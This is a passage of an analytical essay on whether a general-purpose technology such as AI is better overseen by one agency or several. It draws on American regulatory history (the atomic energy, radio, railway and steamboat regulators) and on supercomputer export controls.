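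The argument holds only if one agency would set the three rules less accurately than three specialised agencies would, and its errors would have to be fairly large. If the single agency missed each best setting by 2, the loss from its errors would be 12. Adding its cost of 10 gives a total of 22, still well below the 30 for three regulators. If it missed each by 3, the total would be 37, and three regulators would be better. The single agency may also cost more than 10, since it might need a separate expert staff for each use, and then smaller errors would be enough to make three regulators the better choice.

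### Expertise in the field of use

One reason to expect such errors is that people learn what a device failure would do to a patient from working with medical devices, not from studying motors or software in general. The FDA's response to the Therac-25 overdoses is good evidence for this, because it relied on knowing what the beam could do to a patient rather than on understanding the code.

The US Supreme Court has reasoned similarly. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the attorney general claimed the power to bar doctors from prescribing controlled drugs for assisted suicide. The Court refused to defer to him, partly because he had no medical expertise. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen objects in *Designing Agencies* (2011) that this treats expertise as fixed. Agencies acquire expertise in response to the powers they have or hope to get, so a new agency could hire doctors and engineers.

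A single agency could build up expertise in each sector, but that takes time, as the Therac-25 case showed. The argument for a single agency is stronger when the expertise needed is in the technology itself, which sector regulators may lack, as NHTSA did when it examined Toyota's electronics. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the same problem among international bodies that work on AI, each of which has to pay for the same scarce machine-learning specialists.

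Expertise is therefore a reason to assign use-specific hazards to sector regulators when most of the relevant knowledge is about the use, and to assign source hazards to an agency that specialises in the technology.

### Existing agencies and their allies

A technology with many uses usually spreads into fields that already have regulators, and those regulators have allies in Congress. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes how members of Congress try to expand the powers of the agencies their committees oversee, because this helps them deliver benefits to their voters. In 2009, for example, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that a climate bill let the USDA, rather than the EPA, certify farmers' emission reductions.

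An agency's staff, the legislative committee that oversees it and the firms used to dealing with it tend to resist moving its powers elsewhere. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, reformers proposed merging two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, but Congress left both in place. A legislature that wanted a single agency for electricity would have to take powers from many more agencies.

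Legislators may also divide a job as a compromise. Freeman and Rossi adapt a model in which one agency cares mostly about cutting car emissions and another mostly about protecting established car makers. The House, the Senate and the president can't all accept either agency acting alone, but all three can accept the middle position the two agencies are likely to reach together.

The territory argument is weakest in assuming that agencies want more power. Gersen reports mixed evidence for this. The EPA insisted it had no authority over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007, and the FDA said for years that it could not regulate tobacco. The USDA likewise declined responsibility for Oxitec's mosquito. But refusing a new and controversial job is different from giving up an existing one, and the failed mergers suggest that agencies and their committees defend the responsibilities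 they already have.

Even if this is right, it explains only why nobody creates a single agency, not whether one would fail once it existed. The argument also depends on timing, since a legislature would meet much less resistance if it acted before the technology's uses had regulators.

### Goals that are hard to measure

An agency responsible for a whole technology would have many goals and might neglect some of them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the basic problem in 1991. Suppose an employer gives a worker two tasks but can measure only one. The more the employer rewards the measured task, the more effort the worker takes away from the other. The employer may do better to pay a flat wage or give the tasks to different people.

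In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole applied related reasoning to government agencies. In their model, officials work largely for their reputations. If an agency has many missions, outsiders learn less from its results about how able its officials are, so the officials have less reason to make an effort. The model therefore favours agencies with a narrow, clear mission.

The legal scholar Eric Biber examined this problem in American agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes his conclusion that agencies consistently do worse on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with measurable ones. For instance, an agency that had to approve computer systems quickly and prevent rare disasters could count its approvals every week, but not the disasters it prevented.

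However, Biber's conclusion is about conflicting goals, and a technology can have many uses without creating much conflict. The CPSC and Europe's data protection authorities each cover many uses but have one main goal. The argument counts against an agency that has to promote a technology, set its prices and prevent its accidents, but it is weaker against a horizontal agency responsible for one kind of harm.

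Dividing the goals can also leave the hard-to-measure one with an agency that other agencies ignore. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving that agency a formal say in the other agencies' decisions. For example, when FERC licenses hydroelectric dams, it must ask fish and wildlife agencies for recommendations, and it can reject one only if it publishes findings that the recommendation conflicts with the law. In other cases the consulted agency has something close to a veto. *The More the Merrier* (Biber, 2012) gives the example of the Fish and Wildlife Service, which can protect endangered species by in effect stopping other federal agencies' projects.

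### A technology that is hard to define

To give an agency authority over a technology, lawmakers must define the technology. If they define it too broadly, the agency has to deal with cases that pose no danger, as Sweden's Data Inspection Board did when ordinary web pages began to count as personal files. If they define it too narrowly, firms can design around the definition, as Scotts Miracle-Gro did when it avoided the USDA's rules by making its grass without DNA from a plant pest. General-purpose technologies keep changing, so even a definition that works at first may not last. The FCC's distinction between communications and data processing lasted about nine years.

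Cihon and colleagues find this objection important but not entirely convincing in the case of AI. The boundaries of "energy" and "the environment" are also unclear, yet many countries have a ministry for each. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body could cover a smaller set of connected issues or govern the hardware that AI needs.

A vague boundary causes more trouble for an agency that issues licences than for a ministry that makes general policy, because firms have to know whether they need a licence. But dividing the work among several agencies creates more boundaries. A single agency has to decide what counts as biotechnology. The American agencies also had to decide whether an engineered mosquito was a drug or a pesticide, and getting that wrong delayed its developer, Oxitec, for years. The difficulty of defining a technology is therefore a weak reason to prefer several agencies,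 unless the boundaries between them follow older, clearer ones, such as the line between food and medicine.

### Which causes are American

Federalism is the clearest cause of divided oversight in the United States. The Attleboro case left a gap in electricity regulation because of the Constitution's rules on interstate commerce, and those rules would have left the same gap for any other product sold wholesale across a state border.

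Congress's committees are another reason authority is divided. Freeman and Rossi also suggest that Congress may scatter authority to make it harder for presidents to control. A president needs Congress to carry out a large reorganisation of agencies, whereas a parliamentary government usually commands a majority in the legislature. In response to the financial crisis, Ireland's government announced in 2009 that it would bring financial regulation together. The US Congress instead created a council to coordinate the existing regulators.

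The United States also commonly divides authority over subjects unrelated to general-purpose technologies. The average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to a count by Farhang and Yaver (2016) cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Fifteen federal agencies have some part in food safety. That several agencies regulate electricity is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that its general-purpose nature led to the division.

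Britain and the European Union are better evidence than the United States that a single agency fits badly, because they have no congressional committees and still left most uses of electricity and biotechnology with separate regulators. The arguments about differing harms, field expertise and conflicting goals would apply in any country. Agencies defend their territory everywhere, but a government with a secure majority can more easily overrule them.

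### What dividing the work costs

The most serious problem with dividing the work is that it can leave gaps where no agency has authority. Gersen called this jurisdictional "underlap" in 2006. No agency had authority over the hijacked cameras that brought down Twitter in 2016. Gaps can appear even where many agencies regulate the same field. Five federal agencies regulated finance before the 2008 crisis, yet some financial firms that were not banks had no federal supervisor. Gersen notes that when it is unclear whether two agencies both have authority, it is often also unclear whether either does.

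A less serious cost is duplication. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, so the government pays for two sets of lawyers and economists. Companies also pay more if they have to meet two sets of requirements. Agencies sometimes spend money fighting each other, as when FERC and the CFTC opposed each other in federal court over jurisdiction. That dispute prompted the Federalist Society discussion *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction*.

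Dividing the work also lets companies take a request to whichever agency is most likely to help, as Agracetus did with its tobacco. In some accounts of the 2008 crisis, large banks appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to hold back a stricter regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. But a company that wants to weaken regulation generally has to lobby every agency with power over it, which costs more than lobbying one. If the agencies can veto each other, however, a company that wants to stop something needs to win over only one of them.

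Vetoes also slow decisions. When a power line crosses federal land, several agencies may have to approve it, and the company cannot start until the last one agrees.

Some of this waste may be justified. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlap between agencies can work like the spare engines on an aircraft. If two agencies each miss one hazard in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one hazard in a hundred.

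The political scientist Michael Ting later pointed out that agencies, unlike engines, can rely on each other. If each relaxed until it missed four hazards in ten, the pair would miss sixteen in a hundred, which is worse than one careful agency. Gersen's summary of Ting's models suggests that overlap helps when agencies disagree with the legislature about policy, but that agencies that share its aims tend to leave the work to each other.

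Dividing oversight of a technology by use gives little of the protection Landau describes, because usually only one agency checks each product. If the FDA misses a fault in a dialysis machine, no other agency is likely to catch it. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with coordination. Two agencies can do the same job without ever speaking, or work closely together on separate jobs.

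### Do the tools of coordination work?

Governments can limit these problems by naming a lead agency, asking agencies to sign formal agreements or write joint rules, sending draft rules to a central office for review, or letting several agencies use one technical body. Most cooperation among American agencies is voluntary, as *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* notes.

Formal agreements are easy to make and common. In 1954 the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would take action against a given company over prescription drug advertising. But courts generally won't enforce such agreements, and agencies can let them lapse. There were 71 agreements on food safety in 2010, yet in 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, had still found inconsistent oversight and ineffective coordination.

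Power lines on federal land are a useful test of agreements that name a lead agency. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits, and nine agencies signed an agreement the next year. Freeman and Rossi report that it had little effect and that companies still applied to one agency after another. A second agreement in 2009 put the department that managed most of the land in charge, set deadlines and required one set of records. In 2024 the Department of Energy made itself the lead again in a new rule, with a two-year limit for federal decisions, which suggests that the second agreement hadn't solved the problem either.

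The best evidence for joint rules comes from cars. In 2009 car makers faced NHTSA's fuel economy standards, planned EPA limits on greenhouse gases, and a Californian limit that 13 other states had adopted. President Obama asked the two federal agencies to write one rule. They had to work around differences between their laws. For example, a car maker could pay a fine instead of meeting NHTSA's standard, but the EPA's law did not allow this. The agencies agreed on temporary, easier limits for companies that sold few cars. They also agreed to use the same tests and reports, so that a manufacturer could sell one range of cars nationwide.

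The GAO found that the two agencies had worked together much more closely than before, with staff often meeting daily. Freeman worked on energy and climate policy in the White House at the time, so she is not a neutral judge, but the GAO's findings support her account.

Conditions were also unusually favourable. The president wanted the rule, the major car makers promised not to challenge it in court, and California agreed to accept it. The two agencies wrote joint rules again in 2012 and 2020, but issued separate ones in 2021 and 2022. Joint rules are rare. Freeman and Rossi counted 139 among the 3,572 federal rules in 2010, or 3.9 per cent.

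The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before agencies publish them and sends the drafts to other agencies for comment. This can expose a conflict, but often after the agency that wrote the draft has made up its mind. Freeman and Rossi could not tell whether the office spent much effort on coordination. For about three decades the review did not cover independent agencies such as the FCC, until a presidential order extended it to them in February 2025.

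How much a coordinating committee can do depends on its powers. The biotechnology committee set up in 1985 could not overrule an agency and lasted only about five years. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010, can recommend how to settle a dispute between financial regulators, but the regulators don't have to follow its recommendation.

Shared technical bodies seem to last longer. Under a 1975 law, NHTSA sets fuel economy standards but uses the EPA's tests to check whether cars meet them. Underwriters Laboratories and NERC play a similar role for electrical products and the grid. These arrangements probably work partly because they leave the hard policy decisions to others. It is much easier, for example, to agree on how to measure a car's fuel use than on how much fuel it should use.

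This evidence is thin, and much of it comes from individual cases. Biber called in 2012 for more empirical research on how agencies respond to each other. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended wider use of these tools on the basis of Freeman and Rossi's study. But Shah argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* (2018) that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate can make it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision and harder for the president to supervise the agencies.

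### Does merging agencies work better?

A government can also try to avoid coordination problems by merging the agencies. The largest recent American attempt was the Department of Homeland Security, which took in parts of the government that had been spread over more than forty agencies before the September 2001 attacks. Disputes over drug investigations continued after the merger, and the GAO warned that they could lead to duplicated work and endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi conclude that a merger can simply move a dispute inside one organisation.

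That may still be an improvement, because the head of one department can settle a dispute that two independent agencies might take to court. The Department of Homeland Security is also a poor test case for a technology regulator, because Congress assembled it in an emergency and many of its parts had little in common.

Cihon and colleagues use the history of international organisations to describe the trade-offs of centralisation in general. A central body has more political power. For example, countries have avoided using trade measures in environmental treaties for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. A central body can also prevent contradictory policies. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to use chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries did not agree to phase these down until 2016.

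The disadvantages of a central body are slowness and brittleness. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38 per cent cut among 125 countries. A central body may also cost companies less to capture, because they have only one target, and if it fails, everything in its charge suffers at once. Having many bodies doesn't always prevent capture, since rich countries and companies can afford to send people to every meeting.

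Some of these lessons don't apply to a national agency. Treaties need each country's consent, so a central body often has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, but a national law binds every company whether it agrees or not. The risks of capture and brittleness still apply, as does the benefit of consistent rules.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but that a bad one could be worse if governments could not replace it. They suggest periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which make an arrangement expire unless its members renew it. These safeguards would also be useful for divided oversight, since agencies and committees make it hard to change too.

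## When has a single agency worked?

In 1946 the US Congress gave all of atomic energy to one new agency before any other regulator had a stake in it, something it never did for electricity, computing or biotechnology. If the main obstacle to a single agency is that older agencies defend their territory, such an agency should have succeeded with atomic energy.

Railways, radio and steamboats also each had one main federal regulator. In all four cases, how well the agency did its job doesn't show whether that job was to govern every use of the technology.

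### Atomic energy

In 1945, few people thought of atomic energy as merely another way to make electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) cites a *Newsweek* article that in effect described a general-purpose technology, listing atomic cars and aeroplanes, small power plants for homes, and tiny generators that would heat or cool people's clothes.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near-monopoly on atomic energy. Private firms could not use it commercially, and the law kept most technical information secret. No other American body has come so close to single-agency oversight of a technology. But the AEC had almost no civilian uses to oversee, because it owned and ran nearly everything itself.

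By 1954 American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first, so Congress let private companies build reactors under AEC licences. The AEC now had to make weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's radiation. Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the agency that later took over the safety work, call these jobs "incompatible" for a single agency.

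The trouble began in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison filed one of the first applications. They asked to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts had reservations. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld the panel's report from Michigan's governor and the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the agency granted a conditional permit. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

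As companies built larger reactors, the AEC's experts began to worry that a reactor that lost its cooling water could melt through its containment building. Safety then depended on an emergency system that would flood the core with water. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested the idea on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of that water escaped through the same break that had let out the cooling water.

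The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that real emergency systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee while seeking President Nixon's support for breeder reactors. It had also moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the breeder programme. This behaviour fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument about measurable tasks well.

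According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission that year. The NRC took over safety in January 1975, and a separate body took over research and development. The Department of Energy absorbed that second body in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

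The split removed the conflict of interest but did not settle how strict a nuclear regulator should be. The worst accident at an American nuclear power station happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, four years after the NRC opened. Some proposals for regulating AI take the NRC as a model, but the most common complaint about it since the accident has been that it is too slow and cautious. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite all its regulations, and the next month he became the first president to dismiss a sitting commissioner, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that recent reforms have made the agency more efficient, but warn that careless changes could damage public confidence.

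The AEC's conflicting goals explain its end much better than the variety of atomic energy's uses does, because most of the uses expected in 1945 never arrived. Only 11 nuclear power plants were operating in the United States in mid-1971, and the AEC did not regulate everything about even those. When critics complained that warm water from the plants was harming fish, the AEC replied that its authority covered only radiation, and the courts agreed until Congress changed the law.

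Radioactive isotopes, by contrast, found many uses in hospitals, factories and laboratories, and the AEC gave up some of its authority over them. A 1959 law let states take over much of the licensing, and in 1975 the FDA took full charge of radioactive medicines. The isotopes are a small piece of evidence that general-purpose technologies resist oversight by a single agency, and the only direct test of that claim in the AEC's history.

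### Radio

Two radio stations that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. The harm is the same whether they broadcast music or guide ships, so it is a source hazard. A station that raises its power becomes easier to hear but makes its neighbours harder to hear. If different kinds of station had different regulators, those regulators would have to check with one another before assigning frequencies.

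A 1912 law made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing radio stations but gave him little power to refuse them. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission* describes two court cases that took away what control he had. The first required him to find room for every applicant. The second, in 1926, involved the Zenith company, which was licensed to broadcast for two hours a week and had used another frequency without permission. The court ruled that Zenith had broken no law. From July 1926 the government could not assign frequencies or limit a station's power or hours, and stations changed frequency and raised their power as they liked.

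In February 1927, Congress created the Federal Radio Commission, a "wholly new Federal body" in the words of its first report (Federal Radio Commission, 1927). According to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*, it had to fit 732 broadcasting stations onto 89 wavelengths, or about eight to each. It could make some stations share a wavelength by broadcasting at different hours, keep others far apart, limit their transmitting power or refuse to renew their licences.

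Disappointed applicants appealed, and at first the appeals court could in effect redo the commission's decisions. In 1930 Congress limited the court mainly to questions of law, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The FCC replaced the Radio Commission in 1934, also took over regulating interstate telephones, and still licenses radio.

This is the longest-lasting success among the four, and radio clearly has many uses. But the FCC mainly controls who may transmit, on what frequency and how strongly. Aviation regulators decide what equipment an airliner must carry, and the FDA decides whether a wireless pacemaker is safe. Broadcasting is the main exception. In 1930 the Radio Commission closed the Kansas station of John Brinkley, who prescribed his own medicines to listeners he had never examined.

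Even access to the airwaves has two managers. The president began assigning frequencies to the federal government's own stations in 1927, and an agency in the Department of Commerce now does so.

Licensing every user also became impossible as radios became cheap. Millions of Americans applied to use citizens' band radio in the 1970s, and in 1983 the FCC stopped requiring individual licences for it. Wi-Fi users don't need licences either, but the FCC sets technical limits for the equipment, and manufacturers have to show that their products meet them. Like Sweden's Data Inspection Board, the FCC kept its remit by no longer examining each user.

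### Railways

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to fill a regulatory gap like the one the Attleboro case later opened in electricity. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that states could not regulate the rates for railway journeys that crossed their borders. Many farmers and mining companies had only one railway nearby, and it could charge them whatever it liked.

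*Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue, 2024) describes the ICC as weak at first. The commission could declare a rate unreasonable but had to ask a court to enforce its order, and the courts were often hostile. Congress gave it the power to set rates in 1906 and to suspend increases in 1910. The commission's staff grew from 142 in 1898 to 2,243 in 1916.

The ICC, like a state electricity commission, could control what a railway charged to carry grain or medicines without regulating the goods themselves. Congress also gave it some safety work, beginning with train brakes and couplings in 1893.

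From 1920 the ICC could set minimum rates as well as maximum ones, and its main job became protecting transport companies from competition. Congress put buses and lorries under the ICC in 1935, and inland and coastal shipping in 1940. A railway is often a natural monopoly, but anyone with a lorry can use a public road. Tens of thousands of haulage firms applied to the ICC for permission to operate, even though their market had no monopoly to control.

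Congress could have made the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) the regulator of all transport. A federal official appointed to study the railways and a Senate committee both recommended giving it aviation, but in 1938 Congress created a new body to regulate aviation instead. In 1961 a study for the Senate reported that the separate transport agencies were arguing over jurisdiction and proposed merging their economic regulation. Nixon's advisers proposed a merger again in 1971, without success. The ICC had already lost most of its safety work to the new Department of Transportation in 1966.

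A congressional study in 1976 found that Congress had kept giving the ICC new goals without removing the old ones. By then railways were losing business to lorries, and economists argued that the ICC's rules raised prices. Congress relaxed the rules from 1976, then abolished the ICC in 1995 and gave its remaining work to a small board. The agency lasted 108 years, so it is hard to call a failure, but it was most useful while it regulated a single industry with a monopoly.

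### Steamboats

The first federal safety regulator dealt with exploding steamboat boilers. In April 1838 the boiler of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed an inspection law that summer. Judges appointed part-time inspectors, and boat owners paid them five dollars per inspection.

The law failed. Inspectors competed for fees, and captains could look for a lenient one at any port along their route (Mashaw 2008, *Administration and "The Democracy"*), the same kind of forum shopping that Agracetus tried with its tobacco. Juries were also unwilling to convict engineers of manslaughter for carelessness.

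In 1852 Congress replaced the existing inspection system for passenger steamers with nine supervising inspectors, who met as a board to write rules, and local inspectors, who received fixed salaries. Inspectors licensed pilots and engineers and tested each boiler with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. An inspector in one district could not relax a repair order issued in another. In 1856 the inspectors examined 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

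The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after it, a fall of 80 per cent. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If newspapers had exaggerated as much before the law, the real fall was closer to 60 per cent.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives better figures for boiler explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries. Its death rates and traffic estimates imply about 900 deaths in 1848–52 and about 230 in 1853–57, although traffic rose by almost half. Average explosions per billion person-miles (one person travelling one mile) fell from 8.2 to 2.5.

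But steamboats had been getting safer for decades. The rate fell from about 80 in 1825 to about 8 in 1852, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. They extended the pre-1852 trend to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 law.

| Period | Actual explosions per billion person-miles | Projected without the 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1848–52 average | 8.2 | – |
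| 1853–57 average | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

On these figures, the earlier trend explains only about an eighth of the fall in the first five years, but about three quarters of the fall by 1860. The law probably made travel much safer quickly, but much of the improvement would have come within a decade anyway.

The numbers are less precise than they look because there were only five explosions in 1853 and the projection depends on an estimated trend. Shortly before 1852, many boats had also gotten a new pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped, which removed one of the main causes of explosions. Langlois and colleagues tested other dates for the break in the trend and found it clearest at 1852. That fits the law's timing but can't fully separate the law's effect from the pump's.

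The inspectors also made at least one serious mistake. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, describes the Evans safety guard, which used a metal with a low melting point to warn of an overheated boiler. The Treasury Department had it installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. It apparently did not work well, the engineers hated it, and it was gone by the early 1860s. With many regulators, a bad device might have spread to fewer boats.

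Steam engines were used almost everywhere by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the inspectors were responsible only for those on ships. Some owners of locomotives and land engines asked them for inspections too, but states, cities and insurers took on factory boilers, and in 1911 Congress made the Interstate Commerce Commission responsible for locomotive boilers. So steam power, one of economists' standard examples of a general-purpose technology, had divided oversight even though its most famous regulator was a success. The inspectors' successor bureau closed in 1946, and the Coast Guard took over its work.

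### The four cases compared

A physical choke point is a place or resource that people must use and that officials can watch or close. A steamboat has to dock, for example, and an inspector can refuse it a certificate there.

| | Atomic energy | Radio | Railways | Steamboats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many parties were licensed? | Few reactor owners, many isotope users | 732 broadcasters in 1927, later millions of users | A limited number of railways, then tens of thousands of hauliers seeking permits | About 1,100 boats and 5,500 crew in 1856 |
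| Was there a physical choke point? | Yes, nuclear fuel, which the government owned until 1964 | Partly, a limited range of frequencies | Yes, the track, but none for lorries | Yes, the port |
| Did one harm dominate? | Radiation, but the agency also had to promote the industry | Yes, interference | Monopoly prices at first, then several goals | Yes, boiler explosions at first |
| Did the agency govern the technology or one layer? | All of it until 1954, then mainly radiation hazards | Mainly access to the core technology | Mainly prices in one sector, then in several | One application of steam |
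| How did it end? | Congress split it in 1974 | The FCC replaced it in 1934 and continues | Congress abolished it in 1995 | Another agency took over its work in 1946 |

No agency in the table governed a technology across many established uses. The AEC came closest, but the uses did not yet exist. The radio and steamboat regulators each focused on one kind of harm and kept doing so until a successor took over, while the AEC and the ICC ran into trouble after Congress gave them conflicting goals. The number of licensees seems to matter less if an agency can stop examining each one, as the FCC did.

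The table doesn't show that any of these agencies failed because its technology had too many uses. Lorries are the closest case, but the ICC struggled with them because there was no monopoly to control.

### Limits of the comparison

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. The steamboat inspectors had both a choke point and one dominant harm, so we can't tell from their success which mattered more. Europe's data protection authorities have lasted with one kind of harm and no choke point, which suggests that having a single kind of harm matters more, but EU law also keeps them in existence.

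These are also well-known American agencies, chosen after their outcomes were known. A fair sample would include proposals that legislatures rejected and small agencies that closed before historians studied them. Conditions that make an agency memorable, such as spectacular accidents, may also win it political support.

It is usually impossible to know what would have happened without the agency. Steamboats are the best case because there is enough data to project a trend. In 1926 an Illinois court began protecting established radio stations from newcomers, much as courts protect property, but Congress acted before anyone could find out whether that would have been enough. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government could sell rights to frequencies instead of choosing who deserved them, and the FCC has auctioned some licences since 1994. In *The Political Economy of Safety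 Standards*, Fressoz compares nineteenth-century France, which set standards for steam boilers, with Britain, which relied on manufacturers to regulate themselves. Such a comparison gives some evidence of what would have happened under a different approach, although the two countries differed in much besides their rules.

The result also depends on which technologies count as general-purpose. Railways and steamships qualify under the broad definition but not the narrow one. Atomic energy would have qualified by the predictions of 1945 but not by its later uses, so a defender of the claim could exclude it in hindsight. Regulation may also have helped to keep its uses few, since no private company could develop any until 1954, but cost and physics were probably more important. Utilities hesitated even after 1954 because reactors were expensive, and an atomic-powered car would have needed tonnes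 of shielding to protect its driver.

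## Can controls on inputs take the place of a regulator?

A government that can't judge every use of a technology can try to control something that every user needs. Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, whether the developer wants it to tutor children or to find flaws in software. An official who decides on a shipment of chips needs to know little about teaching or software. If this worked well enough, a small licensing office might do much of a single regulator's job without expertise in each field of use.

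Inputs are also easier to monitor than uses. A few companies may make an input while millions of people use the finished technology, and officials can count physical inputs at borders or in the buildings that house them.

Such a control is likely to last only if:

- a few suppliers make the input, and the countries where they operate apply the same rule;
- inspectors can recognise the input and measure what matters about it;
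- users have no ordinary substitute;
- the amount needed to do harm stays roughly the same for years.

Nuclear fuel comes close to meeting all four conditions, which helped the Atomic Energy Commission keep control of it. Computers, microbes and AI chips each fail to meet at least one.

### Fast computers

From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block each other's sales. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes the early controls on supercomputers as fairly simple, because only a few machines existed and American firms made almost all of them. In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main manufacturer, to coordinate sales to third countries.

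By the early 1990s the US Commerce Department was using a single measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed an export licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation, which used the machine's design rather than a test. An exporter rated each processing unit by how fast it could do arithmetic, adjusted the rate for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the adjusted rates into one figure.

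CoCom ended in 1994, and the voluntary arrangement that replaced it gave members no power to block each other's sales. From 1996 the American rules sorted countries into four groups by security risk. The table gives the limits for the group that included China and Russia. At first, civilian buyers in that group had a higher limit than military ones. Its figures for 1992 and 1994 are the government's general definition of a supercomputer.

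| Announced or issued | Computers above this speed needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | A new measure replaced MTOPS |

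Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about once a year, partly because ordinary chips became so fast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*, officials were already saying in 1995 that laptops contained what had once counted as supercomputer technology. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

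The other reason was that buyers could link many slow machines, none of which needed a licence, into one fast system. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built such clusters from readily available parts and reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. A research centre in India had one. GAO called the system of controlling individual machines ineffective.

But clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that building a cluster was easier than running one, because the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand without the manufacturer's software. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 also concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone supercomputer.

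Reviewers agreed that MTOPS, the measure of speed used in computer export controls, was obsolete. A Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments called it a poor benchmark in 1995. GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, recommended dropping it in 2000 and 2001. The think tank also thought no other measure of speed would work. The Clinton administration said in January 2001 that it would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. But Congress had written the MTOPS limits into a 1997 law, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

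The government finally changed the formula in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure, MTOPS, had rated machines built from cheap chips as equal to vector supercomputers, even though vector machines mattered more to weapons designers. The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave vector processors three times the weight of others. A vector machine needed a licence above about 0.8 trillion operations a second, and any other machine above 2.5 trillion.

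Technology doesn't explain the whole rise in the limit. GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of its 1998 work, reports no sign that countries such as China could freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a claim that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies named in the president's report was making them. The claim had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign supply.

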